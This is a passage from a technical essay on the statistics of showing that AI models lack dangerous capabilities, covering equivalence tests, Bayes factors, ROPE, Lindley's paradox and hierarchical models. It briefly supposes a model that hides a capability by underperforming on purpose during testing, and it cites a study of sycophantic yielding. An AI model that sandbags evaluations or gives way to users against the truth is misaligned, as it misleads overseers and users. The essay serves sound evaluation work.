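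AI researchers more often justify a margin by comparing it with some other gap. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* uses a 3-point margin, partly because moving to the next larger model gained at least 5.2 points. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a 5-point margin because the gap between its top group of models and the next group was 30 to 48 points. This reasoning is sound enough for choosing a model, but it would be a poor argument about danger, because a difference can be small compared with the gap between two models and still be enough to help an attacker.

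Regulators can also set the margin by convention. Lakens gives the example of drug rules that treat differences of up to 20% as not clinically relevant. A convention like this stops companies from choosing a margin that suits their own product, and AI regulators could set margins for the same reason. They couldn't use the 20% figure, because it reflects a judgement about drugs.

A third basis for the margin is the variation that occurs without any treatment. If two training runs with the same settings differ by 2 points, a 1-point difference after a treatment is weak evidence that the treatment had an effect. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) set its margin at twice a previously measured tolerance. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), which compares ways of routing text through a model's components, two runs of one design differed significantly even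 though only their random starting points were different. Singh found that changing only the sample of text used to calibrate the compression reversed the ranking of two compression methods in 5 of 8 comparisons.

Variation between training runs can show that a margin is too narrow to be useful, but not that it is safe. If a dangerous ability varies by 10 points between runs, some of the resulting models may be dangerous, and a 10-point margin would treat that difference as too small to matter.

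Lakens suggests that researchers with no other basis for choosing a margin set it at the smallest difference their study has enough power to rule out. With 100 people in each group, that is 0.41 standard deviations. Lakens accepts that the result won't convince anyone who cares about smaller effects. This approach is a problem for safety claims, because the less data developers collect, the wider their margin becomes. On the multiple-choice test above, the margin would be 18 points with 100 questions per model.

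### Margins chosen after the results

All of these approaches depend on fixing the margin before anyone sees the data. In the 200-question study the interval ended at +8.3 points, so an evaluator who chose the margin afterwards could pick 8.5 and declare the models equivalent. Any data will pass with a wide enough margin, so the 5% limit on errors doesn't hold when the margin is chosen afterwards.

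Many people claim equivalence without stating a margin. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, taken from research papers, model cards and software documentation. None gave a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six quoted a measured result. Sample size was less of a problem. By Singh's somewhat lenient formula, only one of the 11 claims that Singh could assess used too few questions for a 2-point margin.

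Researchers can show how much their conclusion depends on the margin by repeating the test with other margins. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, 5 of 10 pairs of designs were equivalent at a margin of 0.02 (in units of the model's prediction error), and all 10 were equivalent at 0.03. *Response drift across frontier large language models* reports results at margins of 3 and 7 points as well as 5. In *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task*, the main verdicts hold for any margin between 2.6 and 3.1 points, a fairly narrow range.

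### Reporting the tightest margin

Researchers can also report the smallest margin that the data would support and let readers decide whether it is small enough. This margin is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% interval. In the example, it is 4.2 points with 1,000 questions each and 8.3 points with 200. A regulator who thinks a 3-point difference matters can see that neither study rules one out.

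Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, use this approach to test whether an old and a new version of an AI model that grades research proposals would agree more if both received the same facts about each proposal. Sharing the facts narrowed the gap by 0.06 standard deviations, and the data excluded any effect of 0.143 or more. Zhang and Yang call this figure an exclusion bound and don't claim equivalence, because they calculated it from the data instead of choosing it beforehand. They also treat a very wide bound as inconclusive.

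*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) applied the same idea to a much larger dataset. Ferrara altered a model's internal activity while it processed a question, then asked the model whether anything had changed. In matched sham runs, Ferrara asked the same question without altering anything. The score was the probability that the model's report pointed more strongly to a change in an altered run than in a sham run, so guessing would score 50%.

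Over 11,216 pairs of runs, the score was about 50.07%. With so much data, even this tiny advantage was statistically significant, and an ordinary test would have counted as evidence that the models could detect changes to their own processing. The equivalence test showed that the advantage was below 0.15 percentage points (p < 0.0001) and below 0.11 points (p < 0.05), but it could not exclude an advantage of 0.10 points (p = 0.081). A difference can therefore be statistically significant and still be too small to matter in practice.

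As a positive control, Ferrara also trained a model to report such changes. It got all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs right, so the test could detect the ability when a model had it. This makes the result far more convincing than a tight bound alone would.

Ferrara tested eight models, but all 11,216 pairs behind the bound came from two of them. The bound also accounts only for random variation, and a choice about scoring mattered much more. Ferrara left out any pair with an unreadable answer. Counting unreadable answers as "no evidence of a change" would have shifted the estimate by 32 times its own size and reversed its sign. Similarly, Singh describes a new rule for extracting answers from a model's text that raised the model's score on a mathematics benchmark from 23% to 57%, although the text itself was unchanged. Evaluators should fix the scoring rules in advance, along with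 the margin.

### Failing to show equivalence

A failed equivalence test doesn't show that the two models differ, just as a nonsignificant difference test doesn't show that they are the same. In Schuirmann's words, equivalence "has not been shown", and a further study of the same products might still show it. In the 200-question example, the data are compatible with a treated model that is 8 points better than the reference, 6 points worse, or no different.

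Inconclusive results like this are common. Singh found that 69% of comparisons involving older compressed models, and 78% of those involving newer ones, showed neither equivalence within 2 points nor a significant difference. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) correctly reports one such result of its own as establishing "neither superiority nor equivalence".

*The Organization of Inference* (2026), a study of how to organise the work of AI models, used a margin of 10 points. One observed difference was also 10 points, in the harmful direction. Because the estimate fell exactly on the limit, the p-value for equivalence was 0.50. The confidence interval ran from a large disadvantage to almost none, so the study neither showed that the difference was too small to matter nor established how big it was.

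If the result is inconclusive, evaluators can collect more data. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) first compared two compressed versions of a model on 150 prompts, and the interval for the difference ran from −9.3 to +1.3 points. The researchers judged that 150 prompts were too few to settle the question and ran the full set. Evaluators should plan such an extension in advance, because a second chance to pass raises the error rate, as it does when they test a single success rate.

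An equivalence test can also fail for purely technical reasons. Kadadekar (2026), in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, studied a method of speeding up a model by having a smaller "draft" model propose text for the main model to check. To test whether an unsafe draft model might make the combined system less safe, Kadadekar compared the main model's scores with and without the draft model, using 16,783 pairs of answers and a margin of 3 points. Of the 27 comparisons, 25 passed. In the other two, both versions had answered every question correctly, so the observed difference and the estimated standard error were both exactly zero, and the formula broke down.

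An exact calculation would have passed both. A version with a true score of 97% or lower would answer all 200 questions in the smaller test set correctly at most about 0.2% of the time. Both true scores are therefore very likely above 97%, so they are within 3 points of each other.

At least one of Kadadekar's reported passes can't be right. In a follow-up experiment outside the 27 comparisons, a change in numerical precision moved one system's score on a jailbreak test by 2.7 points, and Kadadekar lists the result as equivalent within 3 points. For the 90% interval to end below 3 points, the standard error would have to be under 0.2 points. That would take about 7,900 pairs of answers even if every answer that changed moved the score in the same direction, and this system had 4,006 pairs across all its tests. The comparison seems to have passed because the difference itself was under 3 points,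 with no allowance for uncertainty.

The main finding doesn't depend on that comparison. Kadadekar trained one draft model to prefer harmful answers. On its own, that model refused only 2% of harmful requests, compared with 93% for the normal draft model. When it worked with the main model, all 4,006 outputs were identical to those produced with the normal draft model. Kadadekar claims this result only for the setting where the main model always picks the most probable next word.

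## How can Bayesian analysis count as evidence for absence?

Bayesian analysis can give the probability that a particular difference is small, which is what people deciding whether to release a model usually want to know. To calculate it, evaluators have to state how plausible they found each possibility before testing. An equivalence test only limits how often evaluators will wrongly declare a difference small, so it doesn't give this probability.

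### The Bayes factor

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing data D:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

P(H) is the prior probability, P(H | D) is the posterior probability, and P(D | H) is how probable the data are if H is true. To compare two hypotheses, write the rule once for "the capability is absent" and once for "the capability is present", then divide the first by the second. P(D) cancels, which leaves:

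P(absent | D) / P(present | D) = [P(D | absent) / P(D | present)] × [P(absent) / P(present)]

The left-hand side is the posterior odds and the last bracket is the prior odds. The bracket between them is the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if the capability is absent than if it is present. The formula treats both hypotheses alike, so the data can count for the null hypothesis as easily as against it. A Bayes factor favours absence if it is above 1 and presence if it is below 1.

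A Bayes factor near 1 means that the data barely distinguish the two hypotheses. Dienes (2014), in *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results*, considers this the main advantage over a p-value, which can't separate evidence for "no effect" from data too weak to show anything. Dienes follows the statistician Harold Jeffreys's convention of treating a Bayes factor above 3 or below 1/3 as substantial evidence and anything in between as weak.

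In the small trial, 6 of 20 people succeeded with an AI model and 3 of 20 succeeded without it (p = 0.45). Those results are 1.9 times as probable if the true success rates are 30% and 15% as they are if both are 22.5%, the shared rate that fits the data best. The trial provides almost no evidence, and the little it does provide suggests that the model helps.

### What 300 failures show

Suppose a model fails all 300 attempts at a dangerous task, and the evaluators compare two hypotheses, "the success rate is exactly zero" and "the success rate is above zero". Under the first, 300 failures are certain. Under the second, the probability of 300 failures is (1 − p)^300 for a success rate p, so the evaluators have to decide how probable each value of p is and take a weighted average. If they treat every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the average is 1/301 and the Bayes factor in favour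 of zero is 301.

This Bayes factor is so large mostly because of the alternative chosen. Nearly all rates between 0 and 100% would have produced at least one success in 300 attempts, so a hypothesis spread over all of them fits a result of no successes poorly. If the evaluators think a model with the capability would succeed at most 2% of the time, and spread the alternative evenly over 0 to 2%, the Bayes factor is only about 6.

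The evaluators could instead ask how probable it is that the rate is below 1%. This question needs no special hypothesis of exactly zero. They start with a prior over all the possible rates and update it. With an even prior from 0 to 100%, the posterior probability that the rate is below 1% is 1 − 0.99^301, or 95.1%. The table shows how both answers change with the range of rates considered possible:

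| Range of possible rates, all equally likely | Bayes factor for exactly zero | Probability that the rate is below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100% | 301 | 95.1% |
| 0 to 10% | 30 | 95.1% |
| 0 to 2% | 6.0 | 95.4% |
| 0 to 1% | 3.2 | 100% (assumed) |
| 0 to 0.1% | 1.2 | 100% (assumed) |

The Bayes factor falls from 301 to 6 between the first and third rows, while the posterior probability barely changes. The posterior depends mainly on the relative weights the prior gives to the low rates that could plausibly have produced 300 failures, and an even prior gives those rates equal weight whether it stops at 2% or 100%. A prior that strongly favoured some low rates over others would change the posterior probability.

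An even prior from 0 to 100% is a very pessimistic assumption for most models, though, because it gives a 99% chance before testing that the rate is 1% or more. With this prior, the 300 failures raise the probability of a rate below 1% from 1% to 95%, a Bayes factor of about 1,900 for "below 1%" against "1% or above". With the prior that stops at 2%, the probability rises from 50% to 95%, and the Bayes factor is about 21. A Bayes factor measures the size of the change, so it depends on the prior even when two evaluators reach almost the same final probability.

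### The region of practical equivalence

Kruschke, a psychologist, proposed a third way to use the posterior, which Harms and Lakens (2018) explain in *Making 'null effects' informative*. The researcher sets a region of practical equivalence (ROPE), a range of values too close to zero to matter, which plays the same role as the margin in an equivalence test. The researcher then finds the 95% highest-density interval, the credible interval containing the most probable values. If the whole interval lies inside the region, the researcher accepts "no meaningful difference". If it lies entirely outside, the researcher rejects that claim. If it lies only partly inside, the researcher withholds judgement.

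With a uniform prior and 300 failures in 300 attempts, the highest-density interval for the success rate runs from 0 to 0.99%. It just fits inside a region of 0 to 1%, so the evaluators can accept that the rate is negligible.

*The HDI + ROPE Decision Rule Is Logically Incoherent* argues that the rule has a basic but fixable flaw. The 300 failures illustrate one difficulty. If the evaluators describe the same posterior using the logarithm of the success rate, different values count as "most probable", and the interval extends up to about 1.6%. The evaluators then have to withhold judgement, although neither the data nor their beliefs have changed. The posterior probability of a rate below 1% is 95.1% on either scale.

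*Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE) Procedure* (2019) gives another reason to prefer the probability to the interval. An "undecided" result could mean that the interval is almost entirely inside the region or spread evenly across the boundary, and the probability distinguishes the two. For most capability evaluations, the posterior probability of being below the threshold is the most useful of these three numbers.

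### Lindley's paradox and the exact zero

When the null hypothesis is an exact value, a Bayes factor can also favour it even though a significance test rejects it. Suppose a model answers 10,000 four-option questions and gets 25.86% right, when guessing would give 25%. The p-value is just under 0.05, so an ordinary test rejects the hypothesis that the model is guessing. But if the alternative hypothesis treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the Bayes factor is about 13 in favour of guessing.

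The disagreement grows with more data. If the model answers a million questions and scores 25.086%, the p-value is about the same, but the Bayes factor in favour of guessing is about 128. For almost any prior, the Bayes factor for the null grows without limit if the p-value stays fixed while the sample grows. Dennis Lindley described this paradox in 1957, and *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) notes that Jeffreys had already set out the facts in 1939.

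Both calculations are correct. A score of 25.086% on a million questions is slightly too high for pure guessing, but far closer to what guessing would produce than to a typical score between 0 and 100%. *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (Wijayatunga, 2025) attributes the paradox to using an exact value in place of a small range of acceptable values. The 90% confidence interval for this score runs from about 25.01% to 25.16%. The model probably does a little better than guessing, but its advantage is well under a fifth of a percentage point, too small to matter for most purposes.

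Replacing the exact value with a range helps only if the range is wide enough. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) notes that spreading the null over a very small range leaves the paradox essentially unchanged. In the million-question test, a range much narrower than the standard error of 0.04 points would make no difference. A range of 24% to 26% would remove the conflict, because the observed score is well inside it.

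An exact zero is also a poor hypothesis for dangerous capabilities because a language model that samples each word from its full probability distribution gives every possible text some probability, however small. Its success rate at any written task is therefore technically above zero. A single success, whether after 10 failures or 10 million, also reduces the Bayes factor for an exact zero to 0. Evaluators usually care whether the rate is low enough, so they should test that hypothesis instead.

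Evaluators should also choose the prior before seeing the results, for the same reason they should fix a margin in advance. Someone who chose the prior's range afterwards could get a Bayes factor of either 301 or 1.2 from the same 300 failures. Dienes suggests basing the range on what is known about the subject. For instance, mentally rehearsing a golf swing shouldn't improve it more than actually practising, so the effect of practice gives an upper limit. An AI evaluator could similarly use the success rate of a model trained specifically for the dangerous task. Reporting the answer under several reasonable priors, as in the table above, lets readers see how much of the conclusion comes from the data.

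### How much can a clean result prove?

Kaur's defence of benchmarks relies on the simplest kind of Bayes factor, which compares two exact rates of harmful answers. Kaur calls the largest Bayes factor that a test can produce on a fixed budget the test's evidential ceiling. A benchmark reaches its ceiling for evidence of safety when none of the answers is harmful.

Let p be the unacceptable harm rate and rp the acceptable one, where r is a fraction such as one half. With n independent prompts, a clean result favours the acceptable rate by:

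[(1 − rp) / (1 − p)]^n

When p is small, this factor is close to e^(np(1 − r)). The exponent is the number of harmful answers expected at the unacceptable rate minus the number expected at the acceptable rate. If evaluators would expect almost no harmful answers at either rate, the exponent is close to 0 and the factor is close to 1, so a clean result is almost no evidence. For a fixed number of prompts, a clean result is therefore weaker evidence when harms are rarer. With 100,000 prompts and an unacceptable rate below about 1 in 72,000, a clean result can't double the odds that the rate has been halved.

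If exactly one answer is harmful, the result favours the unacceptable rate by:

(1/r) × [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^(n − 1)

The factor 1/r appears because one particular harmful answer is 1/r times as probable at the higher rate. The rest accounts for the other n − 1 prompts, which produced no harm and so favour the lower rate. A single harmful answer and a clean result are equally strong evidence, in opposite directions, when np(1 − r) = ln(1/r) − np(1 − r). Solving for p gives Kaur's crossing rate:

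p = ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r))

The derivation is sound, and the approximation is very accurate at these low rates. For 520 prompts and a halving of the harm rate, the crossing rate, below which one harmful answer outweighs a clean result, is 0.133%. At 0.1%, one harmful answer multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.54, while a clean result multiplies the odds of the lower rate by only 1.30. Above the crossing rate, the clean result is stronger evidence. At twice the crossing rate, about 0.27%, a single harmful answer favours neither rate, and above that it favours the lower one.

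These results depend on which rate counts as acceptable. If the acceptable rate is zero instead of half the unacceptable one, 520 prompts with no harmful answers give a factor of 1.68 instead of 1.30 when the unacceptable rate is 0.1%. A single harmful answer then rules out the acceptable hypothesis, however many harmless answers there are, so there is no crossing rate.

Better elicitation raises the ceiling with far less effort than extra prompts do. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a full campaign by skilled testers would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign would then favour "acceptable" by a factor of 9, as much as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, a failure would give a factor of only 1.5. Readers therefore need evaluators to report how often an attack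 succeeds against acceptable models as well as dangerous ones.

### From evidence to a decision

A Bayes factor can also support a decision if someone states how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model would be L times as bad as needlessly delaying an acceptable one, and let O be the prior odds that the model is dangerous. After the test, the expected loss from release is L times the probability that the model is dangerous, and the expected loss from delay is the probability that it is acceptable. Release has the lower expected loss when the posterior odds of danger are below 1/L. Those posterior odds equal O divided by the Bayes factor for "acceptable", so the Bayes factor must exceed L × O for release to be the better choice.

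Kaur gives the example of a regulator who considers a dangerous release 100 times as bad as a delay and starts with even odds. The Bayes factor then has to be at least 100. If the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable rate, this takes 915 clean prompts for an unacceptable rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1%, and 92,097 for 0.01%.

The number of prompts needed grows with the logarithm of L × O, so the cost ratio and the prior odds have a limited effect on it. With a 1% unacceptable rate, a regulator who starts with a 10% probability of danger needs 478 clean prompts, and one who starts with 90% needs 1,351. With even odds, raising L from 100 to a million only triples the requirement, to 2,743 prompts, while a harm rate ten times lower raises it tenfold. People who disagree widely about the costs could therefore still agree on roughly how large the test should be.

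The result depends, however, on which hypotheses evaluators include. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that a model lacks a capability, a 40% chance that it has the capability and would show it in the test, and a 10% chance that it has the capability but would fail anyway, because the prompting is poor or the model underperforms on purpose. A long run of failures all but rules out the second possibility, but it can't distinguish a missing capability from a hidden one. The probability of a hidden capability rises from 10% to about 17%, and further failures won't reduce it. An evaluator who leaves out that possibility will calculate a probability of danger close to zero.

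### Bayesian and equivalence tests on the same data

Harms and Lakens used several methods to analyse an invented trial in which 664 people with back pain either took a meditation class or stayed on a waiting list. On a 100 mm scale, pain fell by 1.9 mm more in the meditation group, and the smallest difference that would matter to patients was 9 mm. An ordinary test found no significant difference (p = 0.10). Both the equivalence test (p < 0.001) and the ROPE procedure showed that any difference was too small to matter. But the Bayes factor in favour of "no effect" was only 2.95, just short of Jeffreys's cut-off.

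The Bayes factor was lower because it compared different hypotheses. Harms and Lakens based its alternative hypothesis on earlier trials of psychological treatments, with an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations, or about 9 mm, and a wide spread. A true benefit of 2 mm would count against the exact null in the Bayes factor, but in favour of equivalence in the other two analyses. It is therefore still uncertain whether meditation has any effect at all, but clear that it doesn't help enough to notice.

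*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to give way when a user disagrees. It tested whether the position of an instruction to answer concisely affects how often models give way. Moving the instruction from the user's objection to the original question made Llama-3.1-8B give way 5.1 percentage points less often. For Qwen3-4B, the change was only +0.7 points over 196 questions. The equivalence test for Qwen3-4B, with a margin of 4.5 points set in advance, gave p = 0.0415, and the Bayes factor in favour of no effect was 11.89.

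The two methods agree here, but both results are sensitive to the choice of margin or prior. The p-value implies a standard error of about 2.2 points, so with a margin of 4 points the p-value would have been about 0.07 and the test would have failed to show equivalence. The Bayes factor almost exactly matches the one these figures give under a common default prior, based on one that Rouder and colleagues published for psychologists in 2009. Under the alternative hypothesis, this prior assigns a 50% probability to effects larger than 0.71 standard deviations in either direction, which is about 22 points here. If the evaluators had scaled the prior to expect effects closer to the 5 points seen in Llama, the Bayes factor would have fallen to about 3.

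Other results in the same study were less clear. In a multiple-choice version with 36 questions, Qwen3-4B gave way 7.8 points less often when the instruction moved. Gupta and colleagues call this unresolved, since the data neither established an effect nor ruled out a large one. (They also report two different p-values for this comparison, 0.017 in one place and 0.10 in others, which makes it harder to interpret.)

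Gupta and colleagues also tested whether, when a user's objection names a specific answer, it matters if that answer is right or wrong. Two of these comparisons gave Bayes factors of 2.64 and 3.95 in favour of no effect. They call the first inconclusive and say that the second favours the null, although the strength of evidence is similar. The second comparison used only 28 questions and found a difference of 4.3 points, so it would not have come close to showing equivalence with the 4.5-point margin from the main test. They accept either an equivalence test or a Bayes factor as support for a null result, which is risky if researchers can choose between them after seeing the data.

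### Error control or direct probabilities?

The main argument for equivalence tests and exact upper bounds is that their error rates don't depend on anyone's prior. The 299-attempt test for a 1% threshold, for example, keeps its 5% error rate whatever the developer believed beforehand. Regulators have good reason to want this guarantee, because developers benefit from a favourable result and could choose a prior that makes one more likely.

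That guarantee doesn't determine what share of the models that pass are dangerous. Suppose half of all tested models are dangerous, with a success rate of 1%, and the other half have a rate of 0.2%. About 8% of the models that pass the 299-attempt test will be dangerous. If 90% of tested models are dangerous, the figure is about 45%, with the same test and the same 5% error rate. A regulator needs a prior to calculate this share, and will probably assume one even without stating it.

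Direct probabilities are also easier to interpret. In *Not All Claims are Created Equal*, Sadeqi Azer, Khashabi and colleagues (2019) surveyed 55 language technology researchers. Most (86%) were at least fairly confident that they could interpret p-values, but only a small share correctly answered a basic question about one. In one of the paper's examples, two systems score 72.4% and 68.9% on 2,376 questions, and a one-sided test gives a p-value of 0.0037. With an even prior, the probability that the first system is truly better is 99.6%, and the probability that it is better by at least 1 point is about 97%. Many readers would take the p-value to mean something like the first of these probabilities, which only the Bayesian calculation provides.

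Some researchers have argued that Bayes factors are also better at detecting equivalence in small samples. Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, checked this claim by repeating the simulations behind it, with 25,000 artificial data sets for each of 1,836 combinations of settings. They adjusted the Bayes factor and the ROPE procedure so that each would wrongly declare equivalence no more than 5% of the time. Both were then almost exactly as likely to detect true equivalence as the best frequentist test, while TOST was a little weaker in small samples. The apparent advantage had come from allowing the Bayes factor more false positives.

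Without that adjustment, cut-offs of 3 and 10 both led to wrong declarations of equivalence more than 60% of the time in the original simulations when the margin was 0.1 standard deviations. The default prior gives only about a 9% chance that the effect is within such a narrow margin, so a Bayes factor of 10 raises the probability of equivalence to only about 50%, and a Bayes factor of 3 raises it to about 23%. To keep the error rate at 5%, Campbell and Gustafson needed cut-offs from 4 to 196, depending on the sample size, margin and prior. A developer who reports "a Bayes factor of 10 in favour of equivalence" should therefore also report the posterior probability.

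A Bayes factor can sometimes also limit a frequentist error rate. Wald's sequential test tracks the Bayes factor between two exact rates, and stopping when it reaches 20 limits the error rate to 5%. Observing 299 straight failures gives a similar guarantee, because it favours a rate of zero over a rate of 1% by a factor of 20.2. This works because the dangerous hypothesis is a single rate at the edge of what is acceptable. When evaluators spread that hypothesis over many rates, the Bayes factor can be large because the data rule out the extreme ones, even if they provide little evidence against rates just above the threshold.

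Campbell and Gustafson conclude that researchers should choose between frequentist and Bayesian testing on principle, because with suitable settings either can reproduce the other's decisions. An equivalence test limits the error rate in the worst case, when the true difference is exactly at the margin. A Bayes factor with the right cut-off minimises the average loss from errors, if the prior fairly describes the cases that come up. They derive this cut-off from the losses and the prior odds, and it is the same as Kaur's. A frequentist normally keeps the 5% error rate however much data there is, while a Bayesian's error rate changes with the sample size.

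For a claim that a model is safe, the worst case matters more, so an upper bound or equivalence test with a margin fixed in advance is the better basis for deciding whether the model passes. The posterior probability also helps whoever has to weigh the consequences, especially when earlier models or related tasks give good grounds for a prior. If a model passes by the bound or equivalence test but has a high posterior probability of danger under a reasonable prior, the evaluators have a reason to keep testing.

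## What changes when the tasks are few, related or repeated?

The bounds and tests so far have mostly treated each attempt as an independent trial. But dangerous tasks are hard to write and expensive to grade, so an evaluator may make 300 attempts by running only 30 tasks ten times each. If a model has failed a task nine times, it will probably fail the tenth time too, and that failure reveals almost nothing about tasks the evaluator didn't include. Ten attempts at each of 30 tasks are therefore weaker evidence than one attempt at each of 300 tasks.

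### The design effect

The standard correction, which Kaur applies to AI benchmarks, divides the number of attempts by a "design effect":

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of attempts per task and ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same task. The correlation is 0 if every task has the same success rate, and 1 if the model either always solves a task or never does. With ten attempts per task and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 300 attempts provide as much information as about 158 independent ones. If all 300 fail, the upper bound on the success rate rises from 1.0% to 1.9%.

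Real correlations can be much higher than 0.1. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran AI agents up to 64 times on each question of two benchmarks. The correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, which requires reasoning and tool use, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents. At the GAIA values, 300 attempts on 30 tasks would give as much information as 38 to 80 independent ones.

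Mustahsan and colleagues regard a high correlation as good because it means that an agent behaves consistently. But it also makes a success rate harder to bound, because each repeat adds less information. They recommend spending a fixed budget on more questions before more repeats. In their example, 100 questions with four attempts each give a standard error 68% lower than ten questions with 40 attempts each.

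How much the correlation matters depends on which tasks the claim covers. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, simulated 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks, with an average success rate of 48%. This average has a standard error of 2.0 percentage points as an estimate of performance on those 20 tasks alone, but 7.3 points as an estimate for the wider population of tasks. Treating all 400 attempts as independent gives 2.5 points, which is wrong for both purposes. A claim that a capability is absent nearly always concerns the wider population, since the test tasks are only examples of what people might attempt.

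A model's results on different prompts can also be correlated if the prompts are similar. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024) found that a model tends to succeed or fail on similar prompts together, and that accounting for this can change model rankings. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, grouped the prompts in several attack benchmarks by meaning. They estimate that the usual methods overstate the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

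But their correction doesn't provide a bound for new kinds of attack. On one set of attacks, the interval for a model's rate of harmful behaviour was 22% to 40% before correction and 24% to 28% after. The corrected interval is narrower, even though the method counts fewer independent prompts, because it estimates the average over the groups already in the benchmark and leaves out uncertainty about untested groups.

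### Results that vary more than chance predicts

If every task had the same success rate, the number of successes per task would follow a binomial distribution. In practice, results often vary more than that, with some tasks solved nearly every time and others almost never. Statisticians call this overdispersion. The beta-binomial model allows for it by giving each task its own success rate, θ, drawn from a beta distribution:

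θ ~ Beta(α, β)

k ~ Binomial(m, θ)

The average success rate is α / (α + β), and the correlation between attempts at the same task is 1 / (α + β + 1). The next table shows the 95% upper bound on the average success rate when a model fails all 300 attempts on 30 tasks.

| Correlation | Effective attempts | Bound using effective attempts | Bound using the beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
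| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| 0.3 | 81 | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% | 9.5% |

The two methods differ because the design effect corrects the variance of an average, and that variance is only a rough guide to the probability of seeing no successes. Kaur therefore calls the effective sample size a heuristic and prefers the beta-binomial.

Neither method helps an evaluator who doesn't know the correlation, and it can't be estimated from 300 failures, because every task has the same result. The evaluator could borrow a value from a similar model that sometimes succeeds, or use the last row, which is valid whatever the correlation. That row counts each task as a single trial, which the model passes if it succeeds at least once in ten attempts. No passes in 30 trials gives an upper bound of 9.5% on the share of similar tasks that the model would solve within ten attempts,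 and the success rate per attempt can't be higher than that share. To get the bound below 1%, the evaluator would need to see no passes on 299 different tasks.

Evidence for overdispersion comes from quite different kinds of test. In *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can rediscover known software vulnerabilities, a beta-binomial model predicted held-out results far better than a binomial one did. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, found the same on a mathematics competition and a test of AI agents. The ranking of agents barely changed, but the standard methods substantially understated the uncertainty. This understatement might not matter much when choosing the best agent, but it matters for an upper bound, which depends directly on the uncertainty.

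Repeated judgements by an AI grader are also correlated. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) estimated how often such graders accept wrong answers. Binomial intervals, which assume that judgements are independent, did not contain the rate calculated from human labels in any of the 42 settings. Beta-binomial intervals, which allow for correlation, contained it in 19 of 21 settings on one benchmark but only 12 of 21 on a harder one.

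### A hierarchical model, level by level

A hierarchical model extends this idea to several levels. Suppose evaluators test several AI models on tasks from several domains, such as cybersecurity and biology, with repeated attempts at each task. One way to write the model is:

1. Attempt: each attempt at task t succeeds with probability θ_t.
2. Task: logit(θ_t) ~ Normal(δ_d, σ_task), where δ_d is the typical level for the task's domain.
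3. Domain: δ_d ~ Normal(μ_m, σ_domain), where μ_m is the AI model's typical level.
4. Model: μ_m ~ Normal(μ, σ_model), where μ is the typical level for all the AI models tested.

The logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). It converts probabilities to a scale without limits, on which 50% is 0 and 1% is about −4.6. Each σ measures how much the units at that level differ. Evaluators choose priors for μ and the three σs, and software estimates all levels together.

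Partial pooling estimates each task's success rate from both its own results and those of similar tasks. In a beta-binomial model with known α and β, the estimate for a task with k successes in n attempts is (k + α) / (n + α + β). This is a weighted average of the task's own success rate and the overall average, with a weight of n / (n + α + β) on the task's own rate. With a correlation of 0.1, α + β is 9, so the task's own rate gets 53% of the weight with ten attempts and 92% with 100. Pooling is useful when some tasks have very little data. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses it to reduce the noise from a task with few questions.

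A hierarchical model can also give an upper bound on the success rate for an untested task. The software draws a set of values for δ_d and σ_task from the posterior, draws a new task's success rate from the distribution at level 2, and repeats this thousands of times. The 95th percentile of these rates is the bound. For a task in a new domain, the software first draws a new δ_d from level 3.

The bound depends heavily on how much tasks differ. Suppose the typical task in a domain has a success rate of 0.5%. One new task in 20 will have a success rate above 1.1% if σ_task is 0.5, and above 5.6% if σ_task is 1.5. When every attempt fails, the data contain little information about σ_task, so its prior largely determines the bound. Evaluators should report the bound under several priors, as they should for the Bayes factor.

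This method assumes that the tested tasks are like random draws from the population that matters. As Milletarì and Kundu point out, no number of extra attempts can make up for an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

### HiBayES

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, have released software for fitting hierarchical models. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the software with several examples. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimated its success rates at 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning.

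A simple average over all the questions would be about 78%, because there are more than five times as many questions in the reasoning domain as in the other domain. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance is midway between the two domain scores. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that averaging those two scores would give much the same estimate, but they argue that it wouldn't give a reliable standard error.

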